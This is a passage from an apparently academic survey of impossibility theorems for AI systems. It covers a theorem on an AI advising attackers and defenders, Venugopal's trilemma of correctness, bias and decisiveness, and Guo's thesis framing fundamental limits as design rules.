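- In at least one game, it leaves the attacker unable to find his.
- It gives everyone the same advice.

It can meet any two by advising the defender privately, advising everyone, or saying nothing. The main proof assumes an attacker who cannot do some calculations that an ordinary computer handles easily. A second version uses a problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

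The paper then considers which condition to give up. Companies can vet users, or the AI can ask questions that a genuine defender would find easier to answer. The AI can also give incomplete advice. In an example with four equally likely situations, the defender's average payoff is 1/2 if the AI tells both sides everything, the same as with no advice. The average rises to 3/4 if the AI reveals only the two situations in which the information favors the defender.

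This result meets most of the conditions for a productive theorem. Its premises are explicit, its relaxations work, and some of them are practical. It came too late to inspire the most practical relaxation, restricting the strongest models to approved users, because companies were already doing that, as Mattsson and colleagues note. It also concerns advice rather than shutdown.

*A CAP-like Trilemma for Large Language Models* (Venugopal, 2026) makes a weaker case. Suppose a user asks whether a scholarship should go to the student with better grades or the one with greater financial need, without saying which matters more. Venugopal conjectures that a model's answer cannot be correct, unbiased and decisive at once, and compares a model that refuses to answer with a database that preserves consistency by not answering.

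But under the paper's definitions, a correct answer must follow from the facts given, and an unbiased one must not make a choice that those facts don't support. A decisive answer therefore conflicts with each requirement separately, while a refusal meets both. This isn't really a three-way trade-off, because the model only has to choose whether to be decisive. The advice to ask for the missing criterion, or to give a separate answer for each possible one, is sensible, but it hardly needs a theorem to justify it.

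*The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling* (2026) also groups its result with CAP, FLP and Arrow's theorem, on the grounds that each allows any two of three desirable properties. This repeats the misleading slogan about CAP.

In the doctoral thesis *The Deterministic Horizon*, Guo (2026) goes further and claims that "every fundamental limit of AI is also a design rule." This is too strong, since FLP became useful to designers only when Ben-Or and others proved that changing a premise makes consensus possible. Guo tries to provide such guidance for designers for sixteen results, each with a boundary that developers can calculate, a penalty for crossing it, and a rule for avoiding the penalty. One result limits how many reasoning steps a model can carry out reliably, whatever its training. Guo estimates this limit at 19 to 31 steps across twelve model designs, which suggests handing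 longer problems to external tools.

A real system has to follow several such rules at once. Guo's thesis covers four subject areas, which form six pairs. It proves a combined result for one pair, reports an obstacle to combining another, and leaves the other four open. PBFT's designers faced a small version of this problem because they had to respect both the one-third bound and FLP.
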